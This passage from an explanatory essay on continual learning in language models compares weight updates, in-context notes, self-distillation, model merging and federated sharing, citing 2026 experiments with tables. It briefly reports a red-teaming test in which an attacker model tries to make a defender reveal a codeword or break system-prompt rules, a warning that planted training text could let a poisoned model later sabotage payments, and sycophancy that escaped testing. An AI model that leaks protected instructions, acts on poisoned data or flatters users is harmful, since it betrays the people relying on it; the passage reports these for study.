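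Many units in these networks had gone dormant, meaning that they hardly ever responded to anything. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing such units during training:

1. The network takes an ordinary training step.
2. Software updates a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. At a very low rate, the software picks the unit with the lowest score, skipping any that are too new to judge. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost one about every 200 steps.
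4. The chosen unit gets fresh random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

The zeros keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does, and further training can then make the unit useful. With this change, the image networks could keep learning through 5,000 tasks. The ant also kept improving once the team added a mild penalty on large weights.

Systematic tests of this kind on large language models were too expensive in 2024. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle the team trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. At first the other languages helped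 with Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the changes were small. The turning point came later in larger models:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary table. With the unrounded exponent, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, so a model seven times larger delays the decline only about fivefold. For a trillion weights it would give roughly 540 trillion tokens, but that extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller.

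If the formula is even roughly right, loss of plasticity wouldn't stop a large model from learning one accountant's job, because a firm's invoices would never come to trillions of tokens. It matters more to a developer who hopes to train a single model indefinitely. It's also unclear whether continual backpropagation would fix the problem in language models, because the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, kept getting worse at learning after its share of dormant units had stopped growing.

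Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the 2024 paper, is more confident. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. The 2024 experiments don't establish that forgetting is curable, because they were about plasticity. In one, the team kept training the network on old material so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Protecting the most useful units might well reduce forgetting too, but that would need a separate test.

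### Did researchers study the wrong problems?

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent too long on forgetting and plasticity. Researchers typically trained small networks on long series of tasks, and small networks suffer most from interference. Today's language models are trained on very different material during pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Lampinen points out that nobody could build a chatbot this way if each stage erased the one before.

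Lampinen attributes much of this to model size and pretraining. In a wider network, the gradients for different tasks overlap less, so an update for one task does less damage to another. Also, when a model seems to have forgotten a skill, its inner layers often still hold the information, and retraining only the output layer brings the skill back.

The newer experiments mostly support Lampinen on size. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less when they start from the same level of performance, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 result in which forgetting grew as models went from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found loss of plasticity even when they mixed all eight languages from the start. This counts against the view, which Lampinen mentions, that the loss is an artefact of abrupt switches between tasks.

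Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the main thing missing from language models. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, but they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as one would expect from that much training. Even a model that never forgot anything could need thousands of examples to learn what an employee learns from three.

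### Learning from one job

A single workplace supplies few examples, and often nobody scores the results. Goedecke recalls that in 2023 people expected companies to fine-tune models on their own code, but a model trained this way doesn't reliably learn how the code works. Goedecke suspects that each piece of data may be too small to matter, or that adapters don't reach deep enough into the model. If careful, deliberate fine-tuning fails, automatic fine-tuning is unlikely to do better.

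Self-distillation tries to get more out of each example. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. With the laptop invoice it would work like this:

1. The student sees only the invoice and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the invoice and also a worked example in which the accountant applies the threshold per item.
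3. At each token of the student's answer, software compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Where the answer names the category, the student might give "asset" a probability of 70% and the teacher only 5%. Training then lowers the student's probability for that specific word, whereas a reward gives only one number for the whole answer. Self-distillation also trains on the student's own attempts, which should limit forgetting for the reason *RL's Razor* gives.

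The team taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. The model also learned three skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

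Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It works only if the model understands the example, so a model with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Student models sometimes copied the teacher model's habits and began answers with "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. The examples came from experts, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations, which contain mistakes, to future work.

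Other forms of self-distillation have held up less well. In one, the teacher sees a successful attempt by the model itself, along with any error messages. Its inventors reported better results in programming than with reinforcement learning, but they had trained and tested on the same problems, changing only some of the checks. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for the test. The share of new problems solved changed as follows, in percentage points:

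| Model | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The models had overfitted to the training problems and wrote less varied programs. Further training can also weaken a model's existing abilities. Self-distillation on chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41% to 78%, but its average score in four other areas fell by almost 17 points. Reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score less, to 69%, but slightly improved the other areas.

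Self-distillation may also harm models that reason at length before answering. A teacher that has already seen the solution has no need to hesitate or try alternatives, so the student can learn to stop doing so. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that this kind of feedback can damage the searching that such models depend on. However, Shenfeld and colleagues used their method to train a reasoning model on medical questions, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 44% while its answers became only slightly shorter. Adhinarta and colleagues tested two other versions of self-distillation, so the results may differ because of the quality of what the teacher sees. An expert's demonstration contains information the model lacked, but the model's own earlier success may not.

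A developer can also get more from a small amount of data by having a model write practice material from it. Lin and colleagues generated many varied exercises from each of a set of Wikipedia passages. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned far more from these than from simple paraphrases of single facts, though it still forgot more than with the sparse method. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, they argue, the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. Their objection holds for some of the accountant's work. A model couldn't invent evidence about which suppliers tend to overcharge, though it could easily invent a hundred invoices to practise the per-item rule, because the rule determines every answer.

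### Weights that change while the model reads

The remedies described so far add training to an ordinary model. Some researchers instead design models whose weights change during use, an approach called test-time training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains one example, Google's Titans, which contains a small memory network that learns to link pieces of the text. When the memory network predicts something badly, the model takes a small gradient step on that network's weights, while old associations gradually fade. The model can later retrieve what the network stored. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights.

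*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learned disappears when the context does. The paper describes an ordinary language model as having parts that update at two extreme speeds. Attention, which looks back over the context, adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which store much of the knowledge from training, never change after release. Nested Learning adds blocks that update at speeds in between.

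Suppose a model has three such blocks, which update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

1. Text passes through all three blocks in turn, and the model predicts each next token as usual.
2. While it reads, each block adds up the gradients for its own weights but doesn't apply them yet.
3. After 1,000 tokens, the fast block applies its total and starts again from zero. The other two keep adding.
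4. After 100,000 tokens, the fast block has changed 100 times, the middle block 10 times and the slow block once.

If new material overwrites something in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and in some versions of the design the fast block can recover it. Most blocks are idle at any given moment, which limits the extra computation.

Behrouz and colleagues combined these blocks with a more flexible version of Titans in a model called Hope. They also fitted the blocks to existing Llama 3 models.

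| Model | Weights | Training in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 760 million | 30 billion tokens, from scratch |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens, from scratch |
| Llama 3 with the new blocks | 3 billion and 8 billion | 15 billion further tokens |

The larger Hope model averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. But it scored only 14.8% at finding one of several similar items in a 16,000-token text, while the standard model scored 61.4%. Keeping attention and changing only the feed-forward blocks removed nearly all of that gap.

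The test closest to continual learning had models study two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translate from both. An ordinary model did far worse than it did after studying only one of them. Adding three levels of memory nearly restored its single-language performance. But the model learned both languages from material in its context, so the experiment measured interference within one stream of text and didn't test whether a model can keep a skill for months. The models were also far smaller than the one-terabyte model behind Composer. Giving each user their own changing weights would also make a service more expensive to run.

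### Testing the model again after every change

Even a method that works on average can spoil a particular model, because training is partly random. Goedecke notes that the same recipe with a different random start yields a model with different abilities. Training on one subject can also damage a model in other areas. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on school maths problems. The further the models moved from their starting point, the lower they scored on both safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less. A developer wouldn't expect maths problems to have this effect, and so has to check everything again after training.

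Cursor runs automatic tests every five hours on one model that all its users share. If 1,000 firms each had a model that learned from the day's work, each model would need its own tests, which would mean 1,000 rounds of testing a day. The 2.5-fold figure for self-distillation covers only training, so this testing would be extra. Less extensive tests would miss more problems, and even OpenAI's full tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Tests could also miss sabotage. Goedecke warns that an attacker could plant text for a model to learn from, then wait until somebody gives that model access to payments.

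All this work may be useful only until the developer releases a better model. Goedecke asks what a firm should do if that happens after its model has learned from the firm's code for six months. What the old model learned is stored in its weights, and an adapter trained on it may not fit the new model. The firm can keep the weaker model or start again with the new one. Starting again would be easier if the firm had kept the original corrections in writing, because it could train the new model on them.

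## Does updating the weights add anything to keeping experience in context?

Retraining a deployed model is expensive and can damage it, so it is worth doing only if the model learns something it couldn't learn from notes and old transcripts in its context. In 2026 several teams compared the two methods using the same model on the same kind of work. Transcripts in context gave most of the benefit when the agent mostly had to find out how a database or a code repository worked, but training did much better when the agent needed a different habit.

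### Four environments, scored before learning

The most careful comparison is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). It used Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 22 | Fixes reported bugs in one Python library |
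| File management | 21 | Writes programs that operate a simulated set of apps |
| Laboratory | 22 | Measures temperatures and melting points in a text simulation |
| Database repair | 44 | Corrects faulty queries to one financial database |

The tasks in each environment arrived one after another, and the team repeated the experiment with five random orders. Each task went like this:

1. The agent made 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights. The share that succeeded was its score.
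2. It learned from those attempts and the grader's feedback, through its context, its weights or both.
3. It attempted the same task again and learned from that too, but these attempts didn't count towards the score.

Since the agent was scored before it had learned anything from a task, any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

For the context route, software placed full transcripts of past attempts in front of the new task, up to about 76,000 tokens. The team tried four rules for choosing the transcripts. The best one kept only successful attempts and stopped adding more when the space was full. For the weight route, the team trained an adapter with either reinforcement learning or self-distillation, in which the teacher saw a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. These are the success rates, in per cent:

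| Method | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only, best rule | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

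Keeping transcripts in context added 20.6 points on its own, and reinforcement learning added 8.2 on its own. If the agent had learned entirely different things from each, combining them might have raised its score to about 57.6%. The combined score was 51.6%, so much of what the agent learned through training was probably also available from the transcripts.

The final 2.2-point gain is uncertain. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context rule raised the mean in four of the five task orders, by 0.4 to 6.7 points, and lowered it slightly in the fifth. But a small real benefit is likely, because reinforcement learning also raised the mean under the other three rules, with the largest gain under the weakest rule, from 43.5% to 49.8%.

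Keeping experience in context worked with surprisingly little material. Under one of the rules, the context space for code repair filled up after about four tasks, and by the end it held transcripts from only about three of the 21 earlier tasks. The success rate still rose from 13.4% to 35.6%. A few worked examples were evidently enough to familiarize the agent with its environment.

Training may matter more over longer periods. Among the smaller environments, the database had the most tasks, and reinforcement learning alone did about as well there as context alone. In two larger environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding reinforcement learning to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points. But the team ran those two with only one task order, so the pattern could be due to chance.

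### Remembered shortcuts and skipped checks

The agent explored much less when it had transcripts. In file management, it almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation because the transcripts already showed which commands to use. It also read less code in the repository and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory.

It also skipped steps it still needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a correction without first running a query. On the last task of one run, it did this in all 16 attempts, while the agents with no learning or with reinforcement learning alone always ran a query.

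Adding reinforcement learning restored many of these checks but not the unnecessary lookups. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt, the agent with transcripts alone found the three roommates, requested $31.25 from each and finished. The agent with transcripts and reinforcement learning calculated that a quarter of $119 is $29.75, requested that amount from each roommate, and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent with transcripts alone succeeded in 10.

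Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a transcript makes the agent more likely to repeat what worked last time, even when the new task needs more. Reinforcement learning rewards the result on the current task, so it can restore useful checks. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In the electricity example, the agent had the right sum before it checked anything.

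The accountant's firm could have the same problem. An agent that has seen twenty correctly booked invoices will probably apply the threshold per item without being told, but it may also stop checking whether the items add up to the total.

### A task where context didn't help

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for weight updates. They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt with several rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always writing formal English. A second model then tried to make it break any one rule. The attacker could send up to three messages per scenario and received feedback after each, so it could improve its attacks.

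The defending model worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and each scenario had its own combination of rules. In the training versions, software stored every exchange and kept updating an adapter while the work went on. It could reuse an exchange for up to 50 updates, a form of replay. The context version had fixed weights and up to 20,000 tokens of feedback on earlier attacks. These are the percentages of attacks the model withstood:

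| Method | Groups it hadn't reached yet | Drop on earlier groups (points) | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The last column favours the trained models, because by the end they had trained on those scenarios. The first column is a fairer test of whether a lesson carries over, and there self-distillation still did more than twice as well as keeping feedback in context. The context version also got worse on earlier groups, although its weights never changed, because new feedback kept pushing older feedback out of its context.

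### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Transcripts from a code repository contain information that the model lacks, such as where a function is, while feedback on an old attack contains few facts that help with a new set of rules. The defender has to get better at obeying every rule under pressure, and telling it to do so may not be enough.

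Another experiment supports this explanation. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to changing its harness, the program around it that manages its instructions and tools. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a better harness matched the best result from training with about 6% as many attempts. On contest mathematics, the 2-billion-weight model scored 0.4% with a better harness and 15.4% with training. The untrained model rambled until it hit the length limit in 96% of its answers. Training cut that to 31%, but no instruction or limit in the harness could stop the rambling. So a change outside the weights works well when the model is missing information, but badly when it can't do what the instruction asks.

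*CLaaS* also tested context under less favourable conditions than Mirtaheri did. Its context version included feedback but not the defender's past answers, so it never contained a full example of a good defence. Mirtaheri's agents had almost four times as much context space and could read complete successful attempts. Adding successful transcripts might have closed part of the gap in *CLaaS*, but *CLaaS* didn't test this.

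Replay helped a great deal. When Fallah and colleagues let each exchange contribute to only one update, self-distillation finished at 45.3% instead of 75.2%. That is still far above the 24.1% for context, so replay explains only part of the advantage. Too much replay can also hurt, as one kind of reinforcement learning improved with up to 25 updates per exchange but collapsed at 50. Mirtaheri's team trained on each batch of attempts immediately and never reused it.

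Model size explains little, since the two models had 8 billion and 9 billion weights, although the larger one is newer and may use its context better. The amount of data doesn't explain much either. In code repair, reinforcement learning had 704 attempts to learn from, but they covered only 22 bugs. The defender in *CLaaS* had at most 300 exchanges, spread over 100 scenarios, so variety may have mattered more than quantity.

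This could also be why self-distillation came first in one study and last in the other. After every failed defence in *CLaaS*, the teacher received much the same reminder that the message was an attack and that the system prompt takes priority. That lesson applies to every scenario. In code repair, the teacher often saw the solution to one bug, which is less useful for fixing the next.

### When people give the feedback

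Both methods can also learn from ordinary editing. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), people wrote paper abstracts or made charts with a 35-billion-weight model. Each person did 20 tasks and corrected the agent's drafts until satisfied. One version of the agent turned these corrections into notes, while another trained an adapter to prefer the final draft over the first.

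| | Context: before and after | Weights: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 81.7% → 85.4% | 82.8% → 86.5% |
| Charts | 77.0% → 86.9% | 69.0% → 81.1% |

The figures are the share of each user's criteria that the agent's first draft met. The two routes did about equally well, and on abstracts the agent learned similar things from both. Only five people tested each combination of route and task, with different people for each, so the small differences in the table mean little.

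The trained agents read 63% fewer input tokens on abstracts and 88% fewer on charts, because they didn't have to reread their notes for every task. But writing the notes required a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues had tried open models and found their notes too poor to reuse.

### New subjects and changed facts

A method that is good at learning new subjects may be bad at replacing old facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested both abilities with Qwen3-8B. In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. A method called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best version, improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain while rewriting the prompt for biology. Only a form of self-distillation ended at or above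 its starting score in all three subjects.

The prompt's failure is easier to repair than ordinary forgetting. A developer who kept the finance prompt could restore it, and the model would do as well as before. The experiment was also a harsh test of keeping experience in text, because it carried a single prompt from one subject to the next.

The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. With GEPA, the model learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With self-distillation, that score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that change the weights, reinforcement learning produced the largest gain on changed facts and did the least harm to performance on unchanged ones.

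Those losses may partly be an artefact of the test, because many of the Wikipedia edits only reformatted an entry or reordered a list and contained no new fact to learn. The paper's appendix repeats the test after filtering out such edits and giving credit for partly correct answers. Self-distillation then preserved the unchanged facts, but the model didn't learn the changed ones. The score for reinforcement learning rose to about 0.22, compared with 0.17 with no learning. These results are better evidence that self-distillation fails to update what the model knows than that it corrupts it.

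When a firm raises its accounting threshold to $10,000, editing one line in a file is clearly better than updating the weights, because the new figure applies immediately and no other knowledge is at risk.

### Using both

A model can learn through both its prompt and its weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with rewriting the prompt, so that the prompt could hold details of the current task and less had to be stored in the weights. The model matched reinforcement learning alone with as few as a third of the training steps, and its answers stayed closer to those of the original model.

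The combined method also preserved the model's ability to learn. When the team trained one model on three tasks in turn, for 200 steps each, the combined method raised the score on the second task by 21.3 points, compared with 2.6 for reinforcement learning alone.

A drawback is that the transcripts and the adapter can come to depend on each other. When Mirtaheri's team removed either one from agents that had learned by both routes, every agent did worse, even on tasks it had seen before. In file management, the adapter without its transcripts did worse than the original model. A firm that trained a model alongside a set of notes couldn't safely delete the notes, and would have to retest the model after rewriting them.

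### What would settle the question

These experiments are small compared with a real job. The models had 2 to 35 billion weights, and most streams had between 20 and 100 tasks. Several teams trained only small adapters. An adapter of the size used in *CLaaS* and by Mirtaheri's team has about 260,000 trainable numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, which contains nearly 17 million. A larger adapter might learn more or do more damage.

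Automatic grading also introduces errors. In one database task, the agents had to count the loans in each of two groups. They found the right numbers, 154 and 16, but the grader rejected answers that listed the 16 first, although the task hadn't specified an order. None of the 64 attempts by four versions of the agent passed. Such errors can also distort training, because the same grader supplies the reward.

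It isn't clear whether weight updates or keeping experience in context would benefit more from a frontier model. Claude Fable 5 made better use of its own notes than earlier models did, which favours context. But training may also do less damage to a larger model. Cursor retrains a very large model on live use, but its published results don't compare that with giving the same model better notes.

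A convincing test would run a frontier model through several thousand tasks from each of a few real jobs, in the order they came up. It would compare four versions of the model: one that resets before every task, one with the best available notes, one with weight updates, and one with both. Each version should attempt each task once, as it would at work, and have the same total budget, which includes testing new weights. People who know the job should grade the results.

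If the version with both notes and weight updates kept increasing its lead over the version with only notes, especially on matters of judgement such as which supplier's invoices look wrong, weight updates would be adding something that context can't supply. If the two still performed equally well after thousands of tasks, notes would be enough for that kind of work. A tie after fifty tasks would be very weak evidence, because fifty tasks may still fit in the context window.

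## If one copy could learn on the job, would all copies know?

Suppose weight updates won that test, and a copy of a frontier model could learn a firm's accounting as a new employee does. Copies at other firms would still lack that knowledge. Learning on the job would meet only the first of the four conditions for pooling, that each copy changes through its own experience. Someone would still have to combine the changes, distribute the result to every copy, and make sure it was useful there.

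In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel mostly assumes a model that improves every day from millions of sessions. Near the end, he admits to "glossing over" the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling many weight forks (versions of a model that have trained separately, for example at different companies). He thinks pooling may be the harder technical problem but expects that "in due time that too will be solved", though he doesn't suggest how.

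### Two perfect models with a useless average

Standard training keeps copies of a model in sync by averaging their updates at every step. If two copies train separately for months, they can diverge so much that averaging their weights destroys a skill they both have.

One example is a model with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by u and then by v. For an input of 1, it outputs u × v, and the right answer is 1.

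| Model | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork B | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both forks give the right output, but averaging their weights produces a model that outputs 0. Further training wouldn't fix that model. If the error is (uv − 1)²/2, the gradient is (uv − 1)v for u and (uv − 1)u for v. Both are 0 when u and v are 0, so the weights never change.

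Averaging fails here because the two weights depend on each other. Fork B's first weight flips the sign and its second flips it back. Large networks have far more ways to change their weights without changing the output, such as swapping two units in a layer along with their connections. Two networks can therefore store the same skill in different places, and averaging them mixes weights that have unrelated functions.

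Averaging works much better when the forks share a starting point. Suppose both start at (1, 1) and drift to (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25). Each still outputs 1, and their average outputs about 1.05. If they drift further, to (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the average outputs 1.56.

Experiments show much the same pattern. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that networks with different random starts are hard to combine even if they learned the same task, while versions fine-tuned from one pretrained model can often be averaged successfully. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five specialist adapters for the same small model and merged them at various stages. Simple averaging worked best when the specialists stopped training early, and lost 14 to 23 percentage points when they trained for five times the ideal length. A method called TIES, which drops small changes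 and resolves conflicts over whether to raise or lower a weight, worked best with specialists that had trained too long. Drift therefore doesn't rule out merging, though these models had at most 4 billion weights and the specialists had learned quite different subjects.

### When both companies are right

Starting from the same weights doesn't make two forks easier to merge when they have learned contradictory rules. Suppose firm A applies its $5,000 threshold to each item, firm B applies it to the invoice total, and each firm's fork learns its own rule well. For ten laptops at $1,200 each, fork A gives "expense" a probability of 95% and fork B gives it 5%. A merged model might end up near 50%, which would make it wrong about half the time on such purchases at both firms. A merging method that kept only one firm's rule would give the other firm wrong answers.

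Each fork trained on invoices from only one firm, so its training never required it to check whose invoice it was reading. Only someone who can compare the two firms' records can see the difference.

### Training one model on everyone's records

A developer can avoid merging separately trained copies by collecting the records and training one central model on them, as Cursor does. This leaves no separate copies to diverge, and if each record is labelled with the firm's name, the model can learn both firms' rules. However, the firms have to hand over their records. Patel expects AI companies to push for this, perhaps by subsidising customers who allow training on difficult, valuable work and denying their best models to customers who refuse.

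The developer could also use the forks as teachers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea that agents could do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. Because distillation matches the models' outputs, it doesn't matter where each model stores a skill.

Developers already combine their own specialist models this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than ten of them as teachers for a single model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The training works like self-distillation, except that a separate specialist teaches each subject, such as a maths model for maths problems and a coding model for programming.

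DeepSeek says this largely avoids the losses common in weight merging. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method and reports a slight loss compared with the separate specialists.

The losses can be larger on tasks outside the training. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled one or more teachers into a model with 8 billion weights. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kinds of maths they had practised, but on harder contest problems they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. Part of this loss came from the teachers, which had also got worse at those problems, but using a larger teacher that was good at them didn't prevent it. On tasks that needed two separately taught skills at once, such as programming with a very long text,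 the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. The forgetting disappeared when the team used both a better teacher and broader data.

A hive mind taught by an accounting fork and a contract-law fork might therefore do both jobs well but struggle with an invoice dispute that depends on a contract clause. DeepSeek's method also requires knowing which specialist to use. The forks of firm A and firm B are both accounting specialists, but they would teach opposite answers for the laptop invoice.

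### Sharing weight changes without sharing records

Federated learning lets organisations train a model together while each keeps its records at home. A coordinator sends everyone the same weights, each participant trains on its own data, and only the weight changes go back. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, give the standard rule for combining them:

new weights = old weights + Σ(nₖ/n)Δₖ

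Here Δₖ is the change from participant k, nₖ is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records. Suppose firm A trains on 900 invoices, which raises a weight by 0.10, and firm B trains on 100 invoices, which lowers the same weight by 0.10. The shared weight rises by 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.08, so firm B receives most of firm A's increase even though its own training lowered the weight.

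Repeating this in short rounds limits drift, as it does in DiLoCo, but doesn't resolve the conflict over the threshold. Some versions deal with the conflict by giving each participant its own variant of the shared model.

Yang and colleagues also say that a participant should join only if its agent would do at least as well with the federation as it would by learning alone. If firm B's agent would book 80% of invoices correctly after learning alone but only 75% as a member, firm B should leave, even if average accuracy across all the firms has risen.

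Keeping records local doesn't fully protect them, since an attacker can sometimes recover the data from a gradient. Written lessons can be riskier, because a careless note may contain a customer's record word for word. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents will have to share more than weights, because much of what they learn is stored in their memory, tools and written rules. *FedEHR-Agents* (2026) proposes this for hospitals, whose agents would exchange lessons about preparing data and building predictive models while patient records stay at each hospital.

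### Notes that a different model can read

Written notes avoid the problem of drifted weights, because the reader doesn't need the same weights as the writer, or even to be the same model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this in *Learning on the Job* (2026) with Mistral Large, an openly available model, and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a bank's customer-service agent in 97 tasks, with another model playing the customer. The agents could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as a success only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state.

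Each agent tried every task four times, finishing the whole set before starting it again. After each conversation it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a shared store, which it could search in later conversations. In one version it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also saw the correct actions after a failure. Finally, each model worked with the finished store that the other had built from corrections, and could add nothing to it. These are the success rates:

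| Model | No notes | Own notes, result only | Own notes, with corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's notes than with none, so lessons can pass between models that share no weights. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, partly because Sonnet's store was complete from the start, while Mistral had to build its own as it worked. Sonnet had also solved many more of the tasks.

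Models often failed at a task even when the store held a useful note. There were 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes but Sonnet solved at least once while building its store. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded in only about 31% of its attempts at them. When Sonnet used Mistral's notes on tasks where the roles were reversed, the rate was 32%, but there were only seven such tasks.

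The readers also faced the same tasks that the notes came from, and the writers had seen the correct actions whenever they failed. Tablan and colleagues argue that the notes were more than stored answers, since the agent had to recognise each situation in a new conversation. But there is little sign that lessons from one task helped with another. By the end of the first round, the store held rules from nearly all the other tasks, yet first-round results were about the same as with no notes. The experiment is good evidence for sharing a solution to a recurring case, but much weaker evidence for sharing a general skill. It was also a single run with perfectly reliable feedback, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

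### Sharing the method and keeping the rule local

Lessons can carry over to somewhat different work. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents share methods but keep each user's preferences private. For example, a procedure for fixing code might help everyone, while one user's preferred way of naming variables might not. In a test on real websites that did not appear in the user's own history, shared experience raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. The benefit was greatest when the user's agent had little relevant experience of its own.

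In a coding test, agents running on three of the four models did worse when they could also see other users' preferences than when they had only their own user's memory. One model's score fell from 56.2 to 50.1 out of 100.

Hou (2026), in *FedWorld*, studied conflicts much like the one between the two accounting firms. Eleven simulated businesses had different policies, so that cancelling an order after shipment might lead to a refund at one and store credit at another. Each had learned some rules about what its actions would do. The table shows how often an agent predicted the result correctly:

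| Kind of case | Own rules only | Everyone's rules pooled | Pooled with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business differs from the majority | 69.4% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| The business agrees with the majority | 73.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| The business's own rules have a gap | 71.2% | 79.4% | 83.6% |

Pooling everything helped most businesses but hurt those with unusual policies. The filter gave priority to a business's own rules. It treated a rule as universal only if at least three businesses, and at least 60% of those the rule could apply to, supported it and no more than 10% contradicted it. It could also recognise rules that held for a smaller group, and it withheld doubtful ones. This was a simulation in which every action had one definite result, so real policies would be harder to sort.

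For the accounting firms, such a filter would probably withhold the per-item rule, since too many firms apply the threshold to the invoice total instead. A more useful shared note would be "find out whether this firm applies the threshold to each item or to the invoice total". Every copy could benefit from that note, although each would still have to ask its own accountant.

### What companies would let out

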